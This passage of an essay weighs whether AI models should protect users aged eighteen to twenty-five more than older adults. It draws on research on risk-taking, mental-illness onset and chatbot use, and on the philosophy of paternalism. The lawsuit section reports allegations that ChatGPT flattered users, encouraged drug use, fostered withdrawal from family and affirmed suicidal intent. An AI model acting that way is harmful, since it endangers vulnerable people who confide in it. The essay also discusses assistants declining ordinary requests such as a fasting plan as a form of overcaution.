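What peers approve of seems to matter more than their presence. *A meta-analysis of susceptibility to peer influence effects in adolescence* covers 79 reports and finds a larger average effect of 0.47. But it includes experiments in which participants learned what their peers thought or did, as well as experiments on mere presence, and it covers both helpful and risky behavior. The 0.47 therefore isn't a better estimate of the effect that Gardner and Steinberg measured.

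People also become less easily influenced by others' views as they get older, but much of this change comes before eighteen. Knoll, Magis-Weinberg and colleagues (2015), in *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence*, asked 563 people to rate how risky everyday situations were, showed them ratings attributed to teenagers or adults, and asked them to rate the situations again. People of all ages moved toward the ratings they had seen, but older participants moved less. Only young adolescents followed teenagers more than adults. A follow-up with 590 people, *Age-related differences in social influence on risk perception*, partly replicated these results and found that the influence weakened from late childhood to late adolescence. The decline may continue a little longer for actual gambles. *Social Influence in Adolescent Decision-Making* reanalyzes an experiment with 157 people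 aged ten to twenty-six, in which the effect of seeing a reckless player's choices fell steadily with age.

Advice can still strongly influence adults. In *Adolescent and adult risk-taking in virtual social contexts*, adolescents and adults made similar choices about high-risk gambles in private, and adolescents took more risks when observed. When advised to take the risky option, however, adults took more risks than adolescents. Adults may therefore need protection from bad advice too.

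Someone writing to ChatGPT alone in a bedroom is not in the situation Gardner and Steinberg studied. But if the nineteen-year-old planning a five-day fast mentions that four flatmates have dared each other to finish it, the research gives some reason for more care. The dare would be a risk cue, meaning something in the conversation, other than age, that makes serious harm more likely. It would also matter if the user were forty, though perhaps somewhat less.

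### Poor control or little experience?

Romer and colleagues argue that the dual-systems model, in which self-control lags behind the pull of rewards, describes only the minority of young people who act without thinking about consequences. These young people tend to have weak working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. Their trouble with self-control usually starts before adolescence and often lasts well into adulthood.

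On this account, most other young people who take risks are exploring, trying things whose dangers they don't yet know and learning from the results. Sensation seekers tend to have better working memory than other people, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they can't control themselves. One of the three researchers followed a group of Philadelphia teenagers over time. The sensation seekers tried drugs at thirteen to fifteen but typically didn't progress to regular use. The teenagers whose drug use increased were much more likely to be impulsive.

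Romer and colleagues also argue that if a gap between sensation seeking and self-control caused most of the harm, the harm should peak in the mid-teens, when the gap is widest. But in the American data they cite, cigarette and marijuana use peaks around twenty, gonorrhea and chlamydia peak between twenty and twenty-four, and binge drinking remains common throughout the twenties. By these ages, sensation seeking is declining and self-control is close to its best.

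This timing fits poorly with the dual-systems model, but it doesn't show that inexperience is the cause. A defender of the model could reply that sixteen-year-olds have the same urges but live with their parents and can't easily buy alcohol, so the harm appears only once they have the opportunity. Cohen and colleagues' results also suggest somewhat weaker control under threat at eighteen to twenty-one. A better test would compare beginners of different ages. If people who first drive at thirty crash as often in their first year as people who first drive at eighteen, inexperience explains most of the danger, but if they crash much less often, age matters as well.

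Poor self-control and inexperience probably each explain why some people take dangerous risks. Restriction and delay suit those with poor self-control, so the assistant might decline to write a day-by-day fasting schedule late at night and suggest coming back to it the next day. Inexperienced users need information and practice, which a refusal wouldn't give them, so the assistant should explain who should never fast, which symptoms mean stopping at once, and why a much shorter fast is a better first attempt.

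Practice is a good remedy only when beginners can survive their mistakes. Someone can learn about betting by losing five pounds, but a first mistake with an opioid can be fatal. Both explanations justify a lot of caution about dangers like that. Which explanation is right matters most when the harm is unpleasant but recoverable.

Romer and colleagues cite evidence that young people respond to information about danger. In an American survey of drug use that began in 1975, fewer adolescents used a drug in years when more of them considered it risky. The correlations were −0.83 for alcohol, −0.80 for cigarettes and −0.63 for marijuana. These figures compare whole years, so they can't show that a warning changed any individual's behavior. A change in fashion or law could have altered both opinions and drug use.

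Accurate information could also encourage some risks. According to Romer and colleagues, many adolescents weigh costs and benefits more literally than adults do, and take a risk when the bad outcome is unlikely. If nineteen-year-olds do the same, an assistant that says a drug seriously harms one user in a thousand may make the drug sound acceptable. Describing what the harm would be like and how to recognize it early may do more good.

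### Overdose, gambling and driving

Official statistics rarely use the range from eighteen to twenty-five, but they still show large differences between age groups. In the United States, drug overdoses killed 8.5 of every 100,000 people aged fifteen to twenty-four in 2024. The rate was 30.4 among people aged twenty-five to thirty-four and 44.2 among those aged thirty-five to forty-four, the highest of any age group (Garnett and Miniño, 2026, *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2023–2024*).

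The youngest group includes minors, which may make young adults look safer than they are. But even if all 3,810 deaths in that group had been among people aged eighteen to twenty-four, their rate would have been only about 12 per 100,000, less than half the rate of the next age group. These rates count deaths per person, not per drug user, so they don't measure how dangerous a single dose is at each age. About 92 percent of overdose deaths at all ages were unintentional and about 6 percent were suicides, so overdose rates can't be used to infer suicide rates.

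An age tier that made ChatGPT more cautious about drugs only with users under twenty-six would therefore miss the ages at which most overdose deaths occur. It could still be worthwhile, but the case for it would have to be that early warnings prevent addiction later.

Gambling shows the opposite pattern. In its *Gambling Survey for Great Britain*, the Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, scores people from 0 to 27 on nine questions about harm and loss of control, and classes 8 or more as problem gambling. In 2025, 10.4 percent of past-year gamblers aged eighteen to twenty-four scored 8 or more, compared with 4.0 percent of past-year gamblers of all ages and 0.8 percent of those aged seventy-five and over. The figure for all ages includes the young, so the gap between them and everyone else is larger than 6.4 percentage points.

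People score higher on the survey than in face-to-face surveys, apparently because they admit less to an interviewer. That makes the exact percentages uncertain, but the survey method would have to affect age groups very differently to produce a gap this large.

Higher participation alone doesn't seem to explain why young people have more gambling problems. The trends report of the Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain (GSGB)* found that, leaving out those who only entered lottery draws, 51 percent of men aged eighteen to thirty-four gambled in 2025, compared with 48 percent of men aged thirty-five to fifty-four. But young adults may choose different games from their parents, and problem gambling is at least five times as common among people who play online slots or casino games as among gamblers in general.

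Leisman and Waksman (2021) write in *The Incidence of Road Traffic Crashes Among Young People* that insurers treat men under twenty-six and women under twenty-three as significantly more likely to have driving accidents. Their article is a short commentary without rates, and insurers count all crashes, most of which are not fatal. Romer and colleagues report a later pattern for alcohol, which accounts for its largest share of driving deaths between the ages of twenty-one and thirty-four and a high share until fifty-four.

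### Illnesses that begin in these years

Some young adults are at risk because they are becoming ill, whatever their attitude to danger. Solmi, Radua and colleagues (2021), in *Age at onset of mental disorders worldwide*, combined 192 studies covering 708,561 people with a mental disorder. About 48 percent had developed it before eighteen and 62.5 percent before twenty-five. That leaves 14 percent who became ill from eighteen to twenty-four, or about one in seven, but the share is much larger for several serious disorders:

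| Disorder | Began before 18 | Began from 18 to 24 | Began at 25 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 48.1% | 34.3% | 17.6% |
| Schizophrenia and related psychoses | 12.3% | 35.5% | 52.2% |
| Substance use and addictive disorders | 15.2% | 33.6% | 51.2% |
| Mood disorders | 11.5% | 23.0% | 65.5% |
| Anxiety and fear-related disorders | 51.8% | 21.5% | 26.7% |

These are shares of the people who develop each disorder, so they don't show how likely a particular nineteen-year-old is to fall ill. Most of the studies also relied on people remembering when their problems began.

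On average, about 5 percent of psychotic disorders begin in each year of age from eighteen to twenty-four, compared with about 3 percent a year over the following nine years. For mood disorders, the figures are about 3.3 percent a year and then about 1.9 percent a year until the mid-forties. New cases are therefore more concentrated in young adulthood, even though most mood disorders begin later and half begin after age thirty-one.

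Eating disorders are the main concern with the fasting request. About a third begin between eighteen and twenty-four, twice as many as at all later ages combined. A nineteen-year-old in the early stages may have no diagnosis to mention and may not yet see the fast as a symptom. This seems a better reason for extra care with fasting and extreme diets than any general claim about young people's recklessness, but it has no bearing on how an assistant should discuss motorcycles or investments. A forty-year-old who has had an eating disorder for twenty years would need the same care, though, and the assistant couldn't tell that from their age.

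Young adults' relative risk therefore depends heavily on the type of harm. The table below compares them with people aged about twenty-six to forty where statistics for that range are available, and with a broader group otherwise.

| Harm | Young adults | Older adults | Young adults' risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem gambling, among past-year gamblers in Britain | 10.4% at 18–24 | 4.0% at all ages | Higher | Gambling Commission |
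| New eating disorder | 34.3% of cases begin at 18–24 | 17.6% begin at 25 or later | Higher | Solmi and colleagues |
| New psychotic disorder | About 5% of cases begin each year | About 3% a year from 25 to 34 | Higher | Solmi and colleagues |
| New mood disorder | About 3.3% of cases begin each year | About 1.9% a year from 25 to 46 | Higher, though most cases begin later | Solmi and colleagues |
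| Gonorrhea and chlamydia | Peak at 20–24 | Below the peak | Higher | Romer and colleagues |
| Road accidents | Raised for men under 26 and women under 23 | Lower | Higher, by an unstated amount | Leisman and Waksman |
| Binge drinking | High | Still high through the late twenties | About equal to the late twenties | Romer and colleagues |
| Alcohol's share of driving deaths | At its peak from 21 | At its peak until 34 | About equal from 21 | Romer and colleagues |
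| Fatal drug overdose in the US, per 100,000 | 8.5 at 15–24 | 30.4 at 25–34 and 44.2 at 35–44 | Much lower | Garnett and Miniño |
| Fatal alcohol overdose | Below the peak | Peaks at around 50 | Lower | Romer and colleagues |

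## Are young adults at special risk when they rely on AI assistants?

Young adults would have more gambling problems and more new eating disorders than older people even without AI assistants. Assistants add to this extra risk if young adults use them more than older people do, use them for more sensitive things, or are harmed more by the same use. People under thirty use chatbots about as much as people in their thirties and forties, but use them more often for emotional support. Nobody has shown that the same use harms young adults more than older people.

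### How much young adults use assistants

For Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the polling organization surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. Of those aged eighteen to twenty-nine, 66 percent said they ever use chatbots, compared with 61 percent of those aged thirty to forty-nine. Two years earlier the figures were 55 and 41 percent, so the older group has nearly caught up. It has also caught up in daily use, but some differences remain in what people use chatbots for:

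| Share of US adults who use chatbots | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
| For diet and fitness information | 30% | 25% | 14% | 7% |
| For medical advice | 27% | 25% | 17% | 11% |
| For emotional support or advice | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| For companionship | 7% | 6% | 2% | 1% |

Emotional support stands out because about 50 percent more people under thirty use AI for it than in the next age group. Requests like one for a five-day fasting plan are almost as common at forty as at nineteen. However, Pew's youngest group includes people up to twenty-nine, so its figures could hide differences between nineteen-year-olds and twenty-eight-year-olds.

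Thrive Agency, a marketing company that compiled data from OpenAI's records, reports that users aged eighteen to twenty-four sent 30.3 percent of ChatGPT messages in March 2026, down from 36.1 percent in April 2025. Users aged twenty-five to thirty-four sent 35.8 percent, but that group covers ten years of age instead of seven. The younger group therefore sent more messages per year of age, about 4.3 percent of the total compared with about 3.6 percent.

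These are shares of messages, so they don't show how much each user writes. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the ages are also self-reported, and the data exclude employer-managed accounts. Both problems probably exaggerate the young adults' share, since a sixteen-year-old who claims to be eighteen counts as a young adult and a forty-year-old who uses ChatGPT through a company account isn't counted. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over thirty-five send a growing proportion of messages in nearly every country, so the young adults' share is falling.

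Gallup's 2026 study covers more than 16,000 people aged fifteen to twenty-two in sixteen countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82 percent had used AI to look up information, 68 percent had asked it for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93 percent of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most AI companion users presumably have human friends too.

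Estimates of how many young adults use AI for companionship vary so much that the surveys can't all be measuring the same thing. Pew found that 7 percent of Americans under thirty did. EMARKETER's *Study shows Gen Z relies on AI for work* describes another Gallup survey, of nearly 2,500 Americans aged eighteen to twenty-eight, in which 23 percent had used AI as a friend and 10 percent saw it as a romantic partner. In Britain, Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that four in five people aged eighteen to twenty-four had interacted with an AI companion. Someone who once tried a chatbot with a personality may say yes to Autonomy's question and no to Pew's.

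How a survey recruits people also affects its results. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, 35.2 percent of 1,805 Americans aged eighteen to forty-nine said they used AI for mental health support at least weekly, far more than the share in Pew's survey who had ever used it for emotional support. That sample came from a commercial online panel, whose members probably spend more time online than most people. Pew recruits its panel at random, so its lower figures are probably more accurate.

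### Three surveys of distress

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025 for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2026). Participants said how often they used AI and answered a standard nine-question test of depressive symptoms, scored from 0 to 27. After the researchers adjusted for income, education and other characteristics, people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. These two estimates are too imprecise to show whether the heaviest users scored highest, as might be expected if AI use caused depression.

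Perlis and colleagues found the link at ages twenty-five to forty-four (1.22 points) and forty-five to sixty-four (1.38 points), but it was not statistically significant among people aged eighteen to twenty-four or those sixty-five and over. The abstract is therefore easy to misread when it says the link was strongest "particularly among younger users". Daily users' odds of at least moderate depression were 32 percent higher at ages twenty-five to forty-four and 54 percent higher at forty-five to sixty-four.

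This survey is the closest available comparison by age, and it doesn't support the idea that young adults are at special risk. It is weak evidence against the idea, though, because only 214 of the 1,855 participants aged eighteen to twenty-four used AI daily. If their scores varied as much as everyone else's, the margin of error on the difference would be about one point either way, and more after weighting. The survey could easily have missed a link as large as the one among participants aged twenty-five to forty-four.

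In a much larger analysis, of nearly 100,000 young adults surveyed in 2023 and 2024, Yusen Zhai and colleagues did find a link. Those who asked AI health-related questions had 52 percent greater odds of screening positive for anxiety and 46 percent greater odds for depression than those who didn't, according to University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression*.

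Those percentages make the differences sound larger than they are. About 52 percent of the people who asked AI about their health screened positive for anxiety, compared with about 43 percent of the others, so anxiety was roughly a fifth more common. For depression, the figures were 47 and 38 percent. The analysis included no older adults, so it can't show whether the link is stronger in young adults. It also predates most current use of AI assistants.

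The third survey, by Jeffrey Lambert and colleagues, asked 2,020 students at the University of Bath directly about mental health support. One in four said they had used generative AI for such support in the previous six months, including more than a third of those with very low wellbeing. According to the University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026), only 9.1 percent of those invited took part. Students who use AI this way may have been more likely to respond, in which case the true share is lower.

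### Which way does the cause run?

People answered each of the three surveys only once, so the results can't show whether assistants make people distressed or distressed people turn to assistants. A third factor could also cause both. For example, a painful chronic illness could make a student anxious and lead them to ask ChatGPT about symptoms.

The Florida figures establish little about harm, because they could arise even if assistants had no effect on anxiety. Suppose that 45 percent of young adults are anxious, and that 29 percent of the anxious ones ask AI about their health, compared with 22 percent of the rest. Then 52 percent of the people who ask will be anxious, compared with 43 percent of those who don't, which are the same percentages that Zhai's team found. Even if assistants slightly reduced anxiety, the people who used them could still be more anxious than those who didn't,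 much as patients in a hospital are sicker than people outside it.

Researchers can use the same kind of data to treat either distress or AI use as the predictor. *Use of AI for Health Purposes and Its Association with Anxiety* treated anxiety as the predictor and found that more anxious students were more likely to use AI for health purposes. It used 2023–24 data from the Healthy Minds Study, a survey of American students. Neuroscience News' *Young People Turn to AI for Mental Health Support* reports that in the following year's data, students with severe depression, anxiety or suicidality were about twice as likely as others to use AI for mental health support. Neither result shows that the distress came before the AI use.

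Zhai does suggest a way assistants could cause harm. A worried person asks about a symptom, gets an answer that reassures them briefly, thinks of a new doubt and asks again. An ordinary web search allows this too, but a chatbot answers every follow-up directly and confidently. This mechanism seems plausible to me at any age, and testing it would require following the same people over time.

Randomized trials avoid the problem because they assign people to use the chatbot at random. A pooled analysis of fourteen trials of generative chatbots, with 6,314 participants, found that the chatbots reduced problems such as depression and anxiety by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. The true average could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.59. Results also differed so much between trials that a new trial could plausibly find anything from serious harm to a very large benefit.

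The trials provide little evidence about age because few researchers have tested these chatbots on older adults. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, for instance, is a randomized trial that recruited only young adults, so it can't show whether people of forty would respond differently. A chatbot that researchers built for therapy and tested for a few weeks may also behave very differently from ChatGPT after a year of nightly conversations.

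### What the families allege

The most serious claims about assistants come from bereaved families. Their accounts are allegations based on conversations that the families and their lawyers selected.

Sam Nelson, a nineteen-year-old college student in California, died of an overdose in May 2025. His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, told the news site SFGATE that he had been asking ChatGPT about drugs since he was eighteen. According to the conversations she shared, ChatGPT at first refused and told him to seek professional help. Over about a year and a half, it allegedly began advising him on drug use and sometimes encouraging it. Nelson had told his mother about his drug problem shortly before he died, and they had started to arrange treatment.

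OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said it designs its models to give factual information, refuse or safely handle harmful requests, and encourage users to seek support from other people. If the family's account is right, ChatGPT followed that design at first but became less cautious as the conversations went on. A stricter rule for nineteen-year-olds would have helped only if ChatGPT had followed it more consistently than the existing rule.

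Zane Shamblin, twenty-three, had recently finished a master's degree in Texas when he died by suicide in July 2025. His parents' lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to withdraw from his family. It also alleges that, during a final conversation lasting hours, ChatGPT mostly affirmed his intentions and did not give him a crisis line until late in the conversation. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking, said it was reviewing the filing, and pointed to changes it had since made to help ChatGPT recognize distress.

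The allegations about Austin Gordon are similar, but he was forty. His mother sued OpenAI in January 2026 after he died by suicide in Colorado. She alleges that ChatGPT became his confidant, described death to him as peaceful and wrote him a lullaby about it based on a children's book he loved. She also says he was seeing a therapist and a psychiatrist. OpenAI called his death tragic and said it was reviewing the claims.

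### Was age the common factor?

The Shamblin suit was one of seven that the same lawyers filed against OpenAI on one day in November 2025. The users in those cases were seventeen, twenty-three, twenty-six, thirty, thirty-two, forty-eight and forty-eight. Four had died by suicide, and the others alleged delusions or other psychological harm. Only Shamblin was a young adult by the definition used here.

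Seven cases chosen by lawyers are not evidence of how common such harm is at any age. If the allegations are true, though, it also happens to people over twenty-five. An age tier ending at twenty-five would have left out five of the seven, and the seventeen-year-old should already have had whatever protection OpenAI gave to minors.

Illness fits some of the cases better than age does. Gordon was in treatment, and Nelson was struggling with drugs. But one of the forty-eight-year-olds, Allan Brooks, says he had no history of mental illness before the conversations that he blames for his delusions. Isolation is harder to assess, because several families allege that ChatGPT helped cause it. Shamblin's parents say he grew distant from them while confiding in ChatGPT.

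The complaints are most clearly alike in how they describe the assistant, GPT-4o, which they say agreed with the user, spoke like a close friend and kept going for hours. Lawyers suing one company over one product would naturally stress what the cases share, so the pattern is weaker evidence than it seems. But it has some independent support. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering and agreeable.

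Hundreds of millions of people used the same model, and most of them didn't come to this kind of harm, so an overly agreeable assistant is probably most dangerous to people who are already ill, intoxicated or in despair. Young adults would be at greater risk to the extent that more of them are in such a state, and several serious disorders do often begin at that age. But making the model less agreeable in long conversations with distressed users would protect people like Gordon as well as people like Shamblin, and OpenAI wouldn't need to know their ages.

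### People who would otherwise ask no one

Restricting what assistants say to distressed young adults could also do harm, because some have nobody else to ask. In *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026), Hao Yu of Harvard Medical School says that only half of the people who need mental health treatment receive it. Assistants are available at any hour without an appointment, and their replies are usually patient. In a survey Yu led, nearly one in five Americans aged twelve to twenty-one had used AI for mental health advice, up from one in eight a year earlier. Most of these users had told neither a parent nor a doctor.

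The earlier survey, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, found that 22.2 percent of those aged eighteen to twenty-one had sought such advice. Among users of all ages in the survey, 92.7 percent found the advice helpful. This is some evidence of benefit, but people may also find advice helpful because it tells them they are right. The complaints against OpenAI describe users who valued their conversations with ChatGPT very highly.

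Many young people find a chatbot about as easy to talk to as a clinician. Insurance Journal (2026) reports on a survey of 3,800 people aged eleven to twenty-five in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. In the survey, 51 percent said it was easy to discuss mental health and personal problems with a chatbot, compared with 49 percent for healthcare professionals and 37 percent for psychologists. The figures were higher for friends (68 percent) and parents (61 percent). The assistant's usual suggestion to talk to someone they trust is therefore realistic for most young people.

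Confiding in someone is less realistic for the loneliest young adults. Gault reports that in the Gallup study, having no trusted adult outside the family was strongly associated with having no friendships, online or in person. An assistant that only suggests confiding in someone offers very little to a nineteen-year-old in that position. According to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026), the study also linked young people's wellbeing more strongly to safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships than to their online habits. Changing how an assistant talks can't fix those problems, though the assistant might help someone find a hardship fund or a way out of an unsafe home.

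The access argument also has a weakness. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026) found that young people who had spoken with a physician about their mental health in the previous six months had 89 percent higher odds of using chatbots for advice than those who hadn't. Many users therefore have professional care and use an assistant as well. They would lose less from a more cautious assistant because they can take the question to a doctor. No survey described here establishes how many users would otherwise have asked nobody.

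### Harm per user by age

To show that young adults are at special risk, researchers would need to know how often assistants cause serious harm per thousand users at each age. No study has measured this. The lawsuits describe a few possible cases of harm but give no way to estimate how many others there are, and the surveys show how many people use assistants but not whether the assistants harmed any of them.

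In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which at the time meant more than a million people a week. The company gave no breakdown by age. The figure also measures distress among users rather than harm caused by ChatGPT, which may have helped many of them.

Researchers would also need to compare users with similar people who don't use assistants. Suppose two in every thousand young adult users attempted suicide in a year, and one in every thousand older users. If the rates among non-users of the same ages were also 2 and 1 per thousand, the assistant would have added no risk at either age. If they were 2.5 and 0.5 per thousand, the assistant would appear to be protecting the young adults and harming the older ones.

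Milder outcomes, such as scores on a depression test, are easier to study in a randomized trial, but comparing age groups takes many participants. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations between a chatbot's effect on young adults and its effect on older adults is about two-thirds of a point on the test that Perlis and colleagues used. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, researchers would need roughly 12,500 participants, divided equally by age and by whether they use the chatbot. That is about twice as many people as took part in all fourteen of the pooled trials combined.

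## Can youth justify protecting an adult from that adult's own choices?

Even if a trial found that assistants harm more users at nineteen than at forty, that finding by itself wouldn't justify limiting what nineteen-year-olds can ask for, because adults may generally take risks with their own lives. Anyone who wants assistants to protect young adults more than older ones also has to explain why that freedom matters less at nineteen.

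The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the best-known defense of this freedom in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may restrict an adult to prevent harm to other people, but not for the adult's own good. He made an exception for people whose faculties are not yet mature, including anyone below the legal age of adulthood. In England that age was then twenty-one, so the exception covered nineteen-year-olds. It no longer does, because Parliament has since lowered the age to eighteen, though presumably not in response to any sudden change in nineteen-year-olds' maturity.

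Mill's exception therefore doesn't settle how mature someone must be. But he doubted that society has much excuse for protecting people beyond childhood. He argued that adults control the whole upbringing of the next generation, so society has itself to blame if many people grow up unable to act on long-term reasons.

### The argument in premises

A case for extra protection that takes this freedom seriously could go as follows:

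1. People sometimes make choices that are not voluntary enough for others to have to respect them.
2. Young adults make such choices more often than older adults.
3. An assistant can reduce the resulting harm by being more protective.
4. The harm it prevents matters more than the autonomy it costs.

Therefore, assistants should be more protective of young adults than of older ones.

All four premises could be true and the conclusion could still be false. If an assistant could recognize involuntary choices from the conversation, it could respond to them in users of any age and not interfere with young adults whose choices are voluntary. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that considering age helps assistants identify involuntary choices. That premise is probably the argument's weakest point.

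### When is a choice voluntary enough?

Soft paternalism means stepping in only where a choice may be uninformed, impaired or not really voluntary. Hard paternalism means overriding an informed, voluntary choice because it is bad for the chooser. Arneson (1998) explains in *Paternalism* that soft paternalists think nobody may restrict a person's substantially voluntary choice for that person's own good.

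The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed the best-known version of this view, using an example of Mill's. A man is about to walk onto a bridge, not knowing that it will collapse. A bystander may hold him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. In *On Becoming an Adult*, Franklin-Hall (2013) explains that Feinberg recognized two grounds for setting a choice aside: the person couldn't help it, or didn't really know what they were doing. The first covers threats from other people and powerful inner compulsions, such as violent passion, mental illness or a strong addiction, but not ordinary weakness of will.

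By this standard, the average differences in self-control between young and older adults are too small to matter. Young adults are somewhat worse at holding back a button press under threat, but that hardly shows that they can't control their actions. The second premise has to rest on the smaller number of young adults who are ill, in crisis or unaware of a danger.

Some requests are probably more likely to come from a disorder or compulsion when the user is young. Eating disorders often begin in young adulthood, so a nineteen-year-old who wants to fast is more likely than a forty-year-old to be in the early stages of one. The same claim may well be false for requests about opioids, where the most likely compulsion is addiction, because overdose deaths are far more common among people in their thirties and forties.

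Ignorance is often easy to fix. If the bystander tells the man that the bridge is unsafe and he still wants to cross, the bystander no longer has this reason to hold him. Franklin-Hall contrasts the man's single mistake with the incapacities of childhood, which affect every kind of choice and which adults can remedy only by letting the child grow up. A nineteen-year-old may not know that eating again after several days without food can be dangerous. That user is more like the man at the bridge than like a child, and an assistant can explain the danger in two sentences.

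### Checking the choice instead of the birthday

A soft paternalist should therefore examine the choice itself. Feinberg thought people could intervene temporarily to find out whether someone's choice was voluntary, and could demand more assurance when the harm would be severe or permanent. An assistant could likewise ask whether the user has fasted before, has a medical condition or has had an eating disorder. A forty-year-old might give more worrying answers than a nineteen-year-old.

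Some people with eating disorders will lie, and others will sincerely deny that anything is wrong. Youth makes an undisclosed illness somewhat more likely, but that is a better reason to ask another question than to refuse. Similarly, a doctor can routinely ask patients over seventy about falls without treating them all as if they had fallen.

Soft paternalism is also easy to stretch. Thaddeus Pope, who defends hard paternalism, argues that Feinberg stretches it to cover cases of hard paternalism. An assistant would make this mistake if it took the wish to fast for five days as proof that the user wasn't thinking clearly. Developers can guard against it by asking whether they would treat the same words from a forty-year-old as a sign of impairment. If not, they are holding the nineteen-year-old to a higher standard and need a reason to do so.

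A statistical difference between age groups is a weak reason to protect adults from their own choices. Franklin-Hall points out that liberals wouldn't normally let a weak correlation justify restricting basic liberties by race, sex or class. Insurers treat young men as risky drivers for longer than young women, but few people would want ChatGPT to be more guarded about motorcycles with a man of twenty-four than with a woman of the same age. Access to a fasting plan is hardly a basic liberty, so a developer may need less evidence than a legislature. But a difference in averages isn't enough if the developer can ask the user instead.

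### Overriding voluntary choices

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly defends coercive paternalism, under which governments would prevent some choices even when people make them freely. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats and limit how much debt people can take on. She argues that people often choose bad ways of pursuing their own goals, and that education and willpower do little to correct this.

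Conly wants to help people get what they themselves want in the long run. This fits the fasting request quite well. The user wants to be thinner on holiday, but much of the weight people lose in five days without food is water, which returns when they eat. Conly would still require a ban to serve the person's own long-term goals, work in practice, do more good than harm and be the most efficient way to achieve its purpose.

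Conly's argument gives no special support to an age tier, however, because she describes errors people make throughout their lives. If she wanted an assistant to refuse to help a nineteen-year-old with a five-day fast, she would presumably want it to refuse a forty-year-old too. She is also writing about laws, which voters can change through their representatives, whereas users don't vote on OpenAI's rules.

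Those who prefer nudges, meaning gentle steering that people can ignore, are more cautious than Conly about overruling anyone. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein explains that they think people who reject a nudge may well have good reasons, but that even they might support bans if the evidence of harm is very strong. This argument too depends on the evidence for a particular harm, and it applies at any age.

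### Do nineteen-year-olds have a will of their own?

So far, age has been only a rough sign of something else, such as ignorance or illness. Some philosophers of childhood give age a more direct role in justifying protection.

Schapiro, in *Childhood and Personhood* (2003), separates two reasons for overruling children: they choose badly, and they can't yet make choices that are fully their own. She thinks only the second can justify adult authority over children without also justifying a great deal of paternalism between adults. A father may insist that his two-year-old daughter wear warm pajamas on a cold night. But if he forced his wife to change her pajamas for warm ones, she could rightly object that he was treating her like a child, even if he was right about the cold.

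Schapiro builds on Immanuel Kant's idea that people must work out their own principles because instinct can't fully guide them. A young child can say what it wants but doesn't yet have a settled point of view from which to accept or reject those desires. On her account, the child doesn't yet have full authority over itself, so a parent who overrules the child isn't usurping that authority.

She compares childhood with severe depression. Suppose a friend decides, during a depressive episode, to leave a job she normally finds satisfying. You might be entitled to trick her into a day out to stop her from resigning, because the depression has taken over her judgment and her decision isn't really hers. People can be severely depressed at any age, so the comparison would support stepping in for Austin Gordon, who was forty, as much as for a young adult, if his family's account of his condition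 is right.

Schapiro treats age differences above the age of majority as morally irrelevant. But in an earlier paper, *What is a child?* (1999), she describes adolescents as characteristically "in search of themselves", trying out identities through friends, celebrities and political movements. Many healthy nineteen-year-olds fit that description.

Schroeder (2020), in *Treating like a child*, replies that lacking a will of one's own also describes many people later in their twenties, and technology executives having a mid-life crisis. Franklin-Hall makes a similar point, citing research on identity which finds that many adults lack firm commitments or have never questioned the values they grew up with. Nearly all nineteen-year-olds will meet a standard low enough to include those adults, while a standard high enough to exclude most nineteen-year-olds will also exclude a great many forty-year-olds.

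Schapiro also discusses Howard Cohen, who argued that even young children should have advisers whose help they could decline, much as adults hire lawyers for decisions they don't understand. Schapiro rejects this for children, but it closely matches how she thinks adults should treat one another. On that view, an assistant should offer an inexperienced nineteen-year-old good advice about fasting and leave the decision to them.

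### The beginning of a life

Franklin-Hall offers a better argument for extra protection, because it works even if young people are as competent as older ones. He distinguishes control over a particular choice from control over the shape of one's life, which he calls life authorship. Life authorship includes work, family, faith and whether to live cautiously or take risks.

A government that required a forty-year-old to live with guardians and attend school would interrupt her career, her marriage and other projects she had chosen. The same restrictions usually interrupt much less at fifteen, when people haven't yet taken up adult roles and know they will gain full control in a few years. Franklin-Hall concludes that adults may hold adolescents to higher standards than they hold one another, provided the restrictions are sincere, likely to benefit the adolescent and part of a normal preparation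 for independence.

Franklin-Hall's argument explains why a parent might be stricter with a sixteen-year-old than with a twenty-two-year-old while admitting that the younger one is more mature. But the twenty-two-year-old, who is treated as an adult in this example, is within the eighteen-to-twenty-five age group considered here. Franklin-Hall defends the line between minors and adults and doesn't propose another at a later age.

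Franklin-Hall's theory could still allow a later age of adulthood, because he thinks the age is largely a convention. A society may set it wherever it best helps young people join adult life, as long as it leaves them enough time to choose a career and start a family and fits with other institutions. It would be unfair, for example, to draft people into the army before they could vote. Clare Ryan describes how becoming an adult now extends well past eighteen, in a phase psychologists call emerging adulthood. Someone could therefore use Franklin-Hall's theory to argue that preparation for life should now last longer too.

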